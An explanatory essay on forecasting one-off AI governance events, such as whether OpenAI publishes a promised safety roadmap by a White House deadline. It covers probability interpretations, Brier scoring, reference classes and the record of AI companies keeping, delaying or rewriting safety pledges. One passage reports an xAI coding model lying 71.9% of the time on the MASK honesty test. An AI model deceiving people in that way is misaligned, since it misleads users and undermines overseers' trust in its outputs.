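# Estimating the probability of one-off AI governance events, such as whether a pledge is kept

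## One-off events and what their probabilities mean

A one-off event has a single chance to happen, under conditions that will not recur exactly. AI governance has many such events, such as a company publishing a promised safety document by its deadline or a law taking effect on its due date. Regulators, investors and rival companies plan around these outcomes and want to know how likely each one is, preferably as a number. Statisticians, philosophers and forecasters have developed several ways to arrive at a number, but they disagree, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "probability".

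One such question in early December 2026 was whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December, as it had promised. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each made a voluntary agreement with a White House task force to announce such a roadmap by that date, form an internal team that monitors model safety, and hire an external auditor. The agreement also calls for them to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027 and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then.

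Promises of this sort are pledges, meaning public promises by a company or government to do or refrain from something. Officials and journalists often call them "voluntary commitments". The December dates put deadlines on an accord that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump made a pledge of his own at the signing, saying he would name someone to oversee the accord in the coming days (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Breaking a pledge can also have legal consequences. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a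 watchdog group, says OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, which may have broken that law. This is one complaint about one company, but *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) describes a third-party review that found leading AI companies backing away from some of their safety protocols.

The roadmap question has no frequency of its own, because OpenAI has only one roadmap due under this accord by 31 December 2026. The outcome will give a frequency of 100% or 0%, whatever the odds were beforehand, and will come too late to help with the forecast. Forecasters can count other promises made by OpenAI and its competitors, but they have to decide which ones are similar enough to this one, and people who decide differently get different numbers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

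Forecasters also have to define the event before they can estimate its probability. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) make this point about harm from AI systems in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The chance that a given interaction with a system causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is large. Similarly, if each of the six companies in the accord has a 90% chance of announcing its roadmap on time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all six do is $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. The headline "AI companies likely to meet White House deadline" could be based on either figure.

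### Four meanings of probability

The oldest reading of probability divides the possibilities into equal cases and counts them. Three of a die's six faces are even, so an even number has probability 3/6. For the roadmap there seem to be two cases, that it appears on time or that it does not, which gives 1/2. But a more careful person might list five: on time and thorough, on time but thin, a month late, a year late, and never. The chance of a roadmap by the deadline is then 2/5, though nothing about OpenAI has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a cleaner example of the problem, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if the chances are spread evenly over side length, 1/4 if over face area, and 1/8 if over volume. Counting equal cases works where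 something in the world, such as the symmetry of a die, picks out the cases, and nothing does that for a corporate deadline.

On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in some set in which the outcome occurred. Anyone can check that share, but, as already described, in a set of one it can only be 0 or 1. Some frequentists have replaced the actual cases with imaginary ones and asked what share an endless series of repetitions would approach. It is hard to see what that could mean for OpenAI's December, since it is unclear whether the White House would make the same demand every time or whether the company would remember the last round. Richard von Mises, who built one of the best-known frequency theories, accepted this limit and held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". He would presumably have said the same of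 a single roadmap. A cruder frequentist might answer 0 because no company has yet met a deadline under this accord. Gasiola and colleagues warn against this reasoning, since a company that wants its product to look safe could then collect little data, observe no harms and report a probability of zero.

Propensity theorists take probability to be a physical tendency, as when a radium atom has an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years. Karl Popper developed the idea in the 1950s to make sense of probability statements about single atoms. The long-run form of the theory ties a propensity to repeatable conditions, so it does not help with one-off events. In the single-case form, which Popper later adopted, the propensity belongs to the whole situation on one occasion. For the roadmap, that situation includes the state of the draft, the lawyers' objections, and how much the company minds annoying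 the White House. On this view the probability has a true value somewhere between 0 and 1, but no one can measure it. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects to single-case propensities for this reason, calling them "metaphysical rather than scientific".

The remaining interpretation treats probability as degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, defined a person's probability for an event by the bets she would accept. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the roadmap appears on time. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 80 cents, her probability is 0.8. This definition applies to any event, including a one-off, but it requires her probabilities to be consistent. If she also values a ticket that pays one dollar if the roadmap is not on time at 30 cents, someone can sell her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one will pay, so she loses ten cents whatever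 OpenAI does. To rule out guaranteed losses of this kind, her probabilities must obey the ordinary laws of probability, which here means that the two prices must add up to one dollar.

This requirement is weak, because one person can give the roadmap a probability of 0.99 and another can give it 0.01, and both can be consistent. But degree of belief is the only one of the four readings that gives a pledge a probability someone can state before the deadline, so in practice forecasts of pledges are degrees of belief. The useful disagreement is about what should constrain those beliefs, and past frequencies are the obvious candidate.

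### From a coin toss to a war

How useful frequencies are here depends on how unusual the event is, which is a matter of degree. In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) ask when a probability can be objective, in the modest sense that most reasonable people would agree on it. They consider four people who each want a probability to help them make a decision. Sarah is offered a bet on a coin toss. John parks on the street and is deciding whether to insure his car against theft for the coming year. Mary is considering an operation that could improve her life but carries serious risks. George has an investment that will do badly if there is another war in the Middle East within the year.

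Sarah can count equally likely cases or past tosses and will probably get the same answer either way. John can't count cases, because his car being stolen and not being stolen aren't equally likely, but he can look up the theft rate for similar cars in his neighbourhood. Mary's physician also has records, but is uneasy about quoting them because the earlier patients differed from Mary in age, weight and blood pressure, and had different surgeons and hospitals. The physician can change the estimate by choosing which patients to include.

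Gilboa and colleagues argue that the difference between the coin, the car and the operation is one "of degree, not of kind", because every event has its own time and place. No two cars are identical, and even two tosses of one coin differ in the mood of the person tossing it. John ignores the differences between cars because they seem not to matter much. That is a judgement of similarity, and Mary's physician has to make the same judgement with more at stake. For Mary, Gilboa and colleagues propose keeping all the past patients and giving more weight to those most like her.

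George's problem is worse, for two reasons. First, he cannot easily define a case. If he counts years, it is unclear how to treat a war that lasted three years or a year with two wars. Second, past wars help to cause or prevent later ones, because governments draw lessons from them and come out of them with goals met or unmet. Mary can learn about her chances from another patient's successful operation, but that operation doesn't change her chances, whereas the end of one war changes the odds of another. The three economists call this a moving target, and they know of no method that would give George an objective probability. On their account, objective probability requires some independence between cases but doesn't require the cases to be identical.

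Where does a pledge belong? On the matter of defining a case it looks like Mary's operation. A pledge has an author, a text and often a date, so nobody need carve up history to find it, and past pledges differ from a new one in ways an analyst can list: who promised, how costly the action was, whether anybody was checking. On independence it looks more like George's war. The six companies signed one accord and watch one another closely. If Google and Meta announce their roadmaps on 20 December, OpenAI will find silence more embarrassing; if nobody has announced by the 30th, less so. OpenAI's own history works on it too, since a company that a watchdog has just accused of skipping a promised risk assessment may take more care over the next document, or may have learned that skipping one costs little. (Mary has a version of this worry, if her surgeon's last operation failed and the patient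 sued.)

Pledges lie somewhere between the operation and the war, and some are closer to the war than others. A company can easily keep a promise to publish a document, whatever its rivals do. A promise to hold back a powerful model for as long as competitors hold back theirs is much closer to the war, because each company's decision depends partly on what the others do. Past frequencies should therefore carry more weight for the roadmap than for a pledge to hold back a model.

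### How to judge a forecast of something that happens once

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that OpenAI will meet a deadline, and OpenAI misses it. That outcome alone cannot show whether her forecast was wrong, because she allowed a 20% chance of a miss. But she has presumably made other forecasts about other events, and the whole set can be judged good or bad.

One test of a forecaster's probabilities is calibration: about 80% of the events given a probability of 80% should happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that this resembles the frequency definition of probability but needs no repeated trials under constant conditions. The events can be unrelated, as long as the same person assessed them all. Earlier calibration studies had asked people about the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and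 the population of the USSR. The test also doesn't assume that each event has a hidden true probability that the forecaster was trying to estimate. Dawid thinks it is usually better to treat a forecast of 80% as an estimate of the event itself, which will turn out to be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Calibration has two weaknesses. First, it takes many forecasts to check. If a perfectly calibrated person gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events, between five and nine of them will happen about 92% of the time, so ten forecasts can hardly expose a bad forecaster. Second, a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run rate of rain every day is calibrated but tells people nothing specific about tomorrow.

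The Brier score deals with the uselessness. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $o_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Here are three invented forecasts from one person:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a promised safety report by its deadline | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
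| An AI law takes effect on its due date | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A central bank cuts interest rates next month | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.14. Somebody who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If the law had taken effect on schedule, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.07, so the score on a record this short is mostly luck.

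The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters who "play the system" by announcing something other than what they think. Squaring the differences removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the score she expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

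which is smallest when $p = q$. The leftover term $q(1-q)$ has a practical consequence. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.01 for a near-certainty of 99%, so two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions or equally hard ones. (Brier's own formula adds up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain" and therefore runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern version. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on it, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time in a spell when it rained on three occasions out of ten.)

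Calibration and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently. *Calibeating*, a paper on testing forecasters, gives an example in which rainy and dry days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated and has a Brier score of 1/4. Another says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one. She is badly calibrated, since it always rains when she says 75%, but she has a better Brier score of 1/16 (lower is better) and is plainly the better person to ask. *Calibeating* concludes that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

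A forecaster's good score gives some reason to trust her next forecast. How much depends on whether skill at forecasting rain or interest rates carries over to corporate promises, which is an assumption until she has a record on corporate promises too. Her own confidence can't replace that record, so someone else should score her forecasts. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose beliefs are consistent, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run, however poor her results so far.

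Scoring comes after the event, so a forecaster facing the roadmap question still needs a way to choose her probability. Three families of methods can help. The first uses past cases. She can count how often the outcome occurred in a reference class (a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of a new one), or give more weight to the cases most like the one at hand. The second, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced, describes how compatible each outcome is with what people know, so it can represent ignorance without turning it into a probability. The third, expert elicitation, collects probability judgements from several people through a structured procedure and combines them.

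## What counts as keeping an AI pledge, and the record so far

Before using past pledges as evidence about OpenAI's roadmap, a forecaster has to decide which ones the companies kept. This is hard because a pledge can have outcomes other than kept or broken.

### Five ways a pledge can end

A company can keep its pledge in full. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at least as good as the outsiders it pays to find such holes. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October 2026. (Anthropic was also the judge.)

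A company can keep its pledge late or in part, and few people would treat a delay of three days the same as one of six months. Anthropic once promised to test its models every three months and finished one round three days late, as it admits in a history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was due to publish a safety framework in February 2025. It published a draft made up largely of placeholders, then a fuller version six months later.

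Companies accused of breaking a pledge often reply that it did not cover the model in question. xAI's fuller framework barred it from deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards that it had not added. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and covered only models that can also work alone for long periods. No independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

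A company can change or withdraw a pledge before the time comes to act on it. Most of the promises to pause AI development, discussed below, belong in this category.

Finally, outsiders may have no way to tell whether a pledge has been kept. Several companies have promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from thieves inside and outside the company, but describing their defences in full would help those thieves.

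The choice of which outcomes count as "kept" can matter more than anything the forecaster knows about the company. Suppose she gives a pledge these invented chances: 55% that the company keeps it in full and on time, 20% that it keeps it late or in part, 5% that it breaks it, 10% that it changes or withdraws it, and 10% that nobody outside can tell. The same beliefs give a 55% probability that the pledge is kept if only full, on-time performance counts, 75% if late or partial performance also counts, and 95% if anything short of a visible breach counts. If she leaves out the changed, withdrawn and uncheckable cases, as someone compiling a dataset might, the probability is $0.55/0.80 \approx 69\%$.

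### The White House pledges of 2023

Sixteen companies made the same eight pledges to the White House. Seven did so in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

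Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on whether they had kept their pledges. The pledges came with no test of success, so the researchers used the pledges' own words to divide them into 30 yes/no indicators. For example, one pledge mentions "empowering trust and safety teams", and a company earned that point if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Their first scores agreed in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%). The whole team discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

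| Company | Points out of 30 | Score | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | yes |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | yes |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | yes |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | yes |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | yes |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | yes |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | no |
| Adobe | 15 | 50.0% | no |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | no |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | no |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | no |
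| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | no |
| Palantir | 11 | 36.7% | no |
| Scale AI | 11 | 36.7% | no |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | no |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | no |

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3%. That is the figure in the full text of the conference paper, and it is the one to use because the company scores reproduce it; the abstract that Wang and colleagues published with the proceedings gives 52%. (The full text also lists Adobe at 36.7%, which must be a slip, since the paper's other averages work only if Adobe has 50.0%.)

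A company scored a point if the researchers found public evidence that it had done what the indicator describes, and a zero if they found none. A zero could mean that the company had not done it, or that it had done it without saying so. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to publish anything. The 224 zeros therefore include both broken pledges and pledges that could not be checked, and because the scores don't distinguish between them, 53.3% is not the chance that a company keeps a pledge.

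Model weights are the clearest case. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on all three indicators for protecting them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and at most two points out of three for the other five companies, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.) The scores measure what companies disclose, so a zero does not show that a company leaves its weights unguarded. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could weaken it, but note that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably publish more than they do.

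Other errors raise the companies' scores. Eight of the sixteen made no audio or image models, yet all eight earned full credit on the pledge to mark AI-made audio and images, because they had nothing to mark. Four indicators cover this pledge, so the eight companies collected 32 points for it. Without those 32 scores, the overall average falls to $224/448 = 50\%$. All sixteen companies also earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers gave credit for good steps even where a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

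The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum has published technical reports meant partly to help companies keep such pledges, which may have raised its members' scores. But the members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write documents, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the forum and scored 36.7%. A little of the gap comes from the scoring itself, since forum membership was the main way to earn one of the information-sharing points.

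Scores varied even more between promises than between companies. All sixteen companies had reported on their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and none had met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. A forecaster who applies the 53.3% average to a new pledge is therefore combining tasks as different as writing a product announcement and giving government testers access to an unreleased model. The 480 scores also come from only sixteen companies, so they provide less information than 480 separate promises would.

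### The Seoul pledge

The closest precedent for OpenAI's roadmap pledge is a promise that sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both named a document and a deadline. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, so a fair count excludes these four.

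METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* about a month after the deadline. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, including ten of the original sixteen. Of those ten, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed. Naver followed in the summer of 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in February 2025, evidently prompted by the deadline. Of the other six, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

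The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test and found that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. If the six companies without a proper framework are among the ten, four others must have published a framework and still failed. The Midas Project names Meta and xAI among the failures.

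Several other counts are possible. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) listed which frameworks set conditions for halting a model's development if safeguards were inadequate. Six of the original signatories had such conditions.

| What counts as keeping the Seoul pledge | Companies out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published something relevant, including IBM's summary and Samsung's device framework | 12 | 75% |
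| Published a framework, including xAI's draft | 10 | 63% |
| Published a framework, drafts excluded | 9 | 56% |
| Had a framework with conditions for halting development, as of December 2025 | 6 | 38% |
| Fulfilled every component, according to the Midas Project | 6 | 38% |

Counting documents shows higher compliance than checking their components, because a company can write a framework in a few weeks but can fail on any one of its many components. Each extra requirement lowers the odds, as with the chance that all six companies meet the White House deadline. The Midas Project's count also depends on its own judgement of whether a threshold is clear enough, and as a watchdog it can be expected to judge strictly. METR said its list was not an endorsement of the documents' contents.

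The 63% has another flaw as a guide to future promises. Three of the ten companies that published a framework had already done so when they made the promise. Of the thirteen that still had work to do, seven (54%) published one. Knowing how far along OpenAI was when it signed would help in making a forecast about the roadmap.

Among the companies that missed the deadline, xAI published its framework six months late. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A forecaster who recorded them as "late" in March 2025 would therefore have overestimated their compliance.

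### Pledges to pause

The Seoul text also allowed companies' approaches to "evolve" if the companies explained the changes publicly. A company could therefore publish a framework on time, remove its most demanding promise a year later, publicly explain why, and still keep the pledge.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Those four are among the six original Seoul signatories whose frameworks had conditions for halting development. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, were not among the nine companies in the institute's index.

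The index is based on the opinions of seven reviewers, who graded the companies on 37 indicators using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. No company got more than a C+. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason for caution about the grades. This matters less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

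Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied the safeguards it had to have in place to the abilities of its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the first version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

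Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. First, if it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in the situation that worries critics most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is careless.

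Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety and the political mood had turned towards competition and growth. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements without help from others. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. Gallagher quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy: the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities. Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

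By its own account, Anthropic changed its policy before the old commitment had required a pause. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". That puts the case in the fourth category, a pledge changed before it applied. Some people dispute that there was ever a firm promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause, and one participant in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said that the policy tied the company to the mast. But the first version contained the word "implicitly", and Anthropic has always called the policy a living document. If a forecaster had asked in 2024 whether Anthropic would keep its pause pledge, nobody could now settle the question to everyone's satisfaction.

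The evidence about the other three companies is thinner. The institute's reviewers say that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The framework still contains firm language, and METR's comparison quotes OpenAI as saying that it does not deploy models above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The reviewers say that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Google had given a reason a year earlier, writing that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that Meta could not reduce. The reviewers say that Meta has since backed away from its pause commitments,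 but they give little detail.

A promise that depends on a future condition therefore needs an extra step in the forecast. If the condition arises, the chance that the company does what it promised is

$$P(\text{kept}) = P(\text{pledge still in force}) \times P(\text{company acts} \mid \text{pledge still in force}).$$

Someone who trusts a company completely on the second factor, but gives the pledge an even chance of surviving until it is needed, should forecast 50%. Forecasters easily overlook the first factor, whether the pledge will survive, because it is usually in force when they read it. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, three times in the first 20 months and five times between February and July 2026. Only one of those revisions removed the general commitment to pause, which is too few to estimate a rate of removal.

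Events since July have made clearer the distinction between a pledge and an action. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI itself improves, and Anthropic based its judgement on what it expects from future models. Under the 2025 wording, meeting such a threshold could have obliged Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place or stop training, but under the current wording it leads to a delay only in the two situations above.

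Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), says the company is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Holding back a finished model is different from delaying the training of the next one, so a question that asked only whether Anthropic would "pause" in 2026 would leave people arguing over which one counted.

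Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and went on to delay a model within the year, but it did not restore the pledge. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down but maintains that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates at the time of the delay. A forecaster who treated the loss of the pledge as proof that no delay would come was mistaken.

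### Writing the question down

Forecasters deal with such ambiguity by agreeing on resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether a forecast event has happened. They write these rules before anyone gives a probability, because afterwards everyone knows which wording would favor their forecast.

"Will OpenAI honour its White House safety commitments by the end of the year?" is a bad question to ask about OpenAI's roadmap. OpenAI made several commitments under the accord, and two are not due until 31 January. "Honour" could mean anything from issuing a press release to producing a plan that satisfies an auditor. If OpenAI announced that a roadmap exists but showed it only to officials, both yes and no would be defensible answers.

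A better version asks: "Will OpenAI publish a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026?" The following rules go with it.

- The answer is yes if OpenAI publishes a document or post, on its own website, that names at least one technical safety control and gives a date or period by which OpenAI plans to have it in place.
- Anyone must be able to read it without paying or logging in. A statement that a roadmap exists, or that the White House has received one, does not count.
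- The document must appear after 29 September 2026, when the companies signed the accord, and before midnight in Washington on 31 December. An older document counts only if OpenAI publicly presents it as the roadmap within that period.
- If the White House moves the deadline or drops the accord, the question keeps its original date and wording.
- Length and quality don't matter beyond the first rule.
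- A named person with no stake in the outcome decides doubtful cases from OpenAI's website and dated archive copies, and publishes the reasons.

Under these rules, the question resolves as no if the roadmap is late or if only officials have seen it. Anyone who cares about lateness can add a second question with the same rules and a deadline of 31 March 2027. The difference between the two probabilities is the chance that the roadmap arrives in the three months between the deadlines. A third question can cover whether the White House will change the deadline.

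With a question this precise, a one-page post with a single control and a single date would count as a yes, even though many people would call it a poor roadmap. The alternative is to ask whether OpenAI "largely complied" and treat the answer as a matter of degree, which is how Zadeh's methods handle vague events. The narrower question is better for a yes/no forecast because people can at least agree on the answer.

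The scores from the White House pledges give a rough idea of what vagueness costs. The two scorers had the same rubric and access to the same kind of public documents, and still disagreed on 24.4% of the scores. Suppose that each of them matched the final score with the same probability $a$, independently of the other. They agree when both match it or both miss it, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.756,$$

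which gives $a \approx 0.86$. A forecaster who had read everything the companies had published, and who judged it as well as one of the scorers, would then predict the final score correctly about 86% of the time. Her expected Brier score could not fall below $0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 0.12$, and none of that error would come from ignorance of what the companies had published.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments state in each pledge what the goal is and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, describing what they did about each promise. A forecaster could then copy the resolution criteria from the pledge instead of inventing them.

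## Choosing a reference class

After deciding what would count as OpenAI publishing its roadmap, a forecaster can find similar past cases and calculate their base rate, the share in which the outcome occurred. But the roadmap pledge fits several reference classes, or sets of similar cases. She could use the record of all the companies that made the 2023 White House pledges, of the six signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, or of OpenAI alone. She could also use past promises to publish a safety document by a deadline, such as the Seoul pledge.

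| Reference class | Cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories of the 2023 White House pledges | 256 of 480 points | 53% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 134 of 180 points | 74% |
| OpenAI alone | 25 of 30 points | 83% |
| Promises to publish a safety document by a deadline (Seoul) | 10 of 16 companies | 63% |

The first three rates only approximate how often pledges are kept, because Wang and colleagues scored published evidence rather than whether pledges were kept. Still, an official whose plans depend on the roadmap would probably prepare a fallback at 53% and might not at 83%.

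This is the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it its standard form in 1949. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it as follows. A case belongs to two classes, $S_1$ and $S_2$. Neither class contains the other, and the outcome $F$ is more common in one than in the other:

$$P(F \mid S_1) \neq P(F \mid S_2).$$

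If we can observe only the rates in reference classes, and never the probability of a single event, there is no unique way to derive that probability from the rates. Measuring two classes' differing rates more precisely does not help, because they would still differ.

Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid to enter. Ten of the people there were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he paid is 1% if he counts as a spectator, 90% if he counts as a Scout and 67% if he counts as a Canadian. (The numbers in this version happen to give Alfred away. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Forecasters are rarely so lucky.)

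### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's answer was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", and most later theories keep some version of this rule. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, illustrates it with a neighbour's dog, Flint. If we know only that 5% of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint has fleas is 5%. If we also know that Flint is a dachshund and how many dachshunds have fleas, we use the rate for dachshunds instead.

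For the roadmap, the rule means narrowing the class for as long as the statistics stay reliable. Six of the sixteen Seoul signatories, including OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum. All six published a framework, so narrowing the class to Forum members raises the base rate from 63% to 100%. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published when they signed. Excluding them leaves Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, with a record of three out of three. Narrowing the class further, to roadmaps that OpenAI has promised the White House, leaves only one case, which has no outcome yet.

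Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that Reichenbach's rule has two conflicting aims, a narrow class and reliable statistics. Narrowing a class usually makes its statistics less reliable, and the rule does not specify how much reliability to give up. Reichenbach knew this, and thought that practical considerations often decide the choice of class. He also thought that, strictly speaking, only sequences of events have probabilities.

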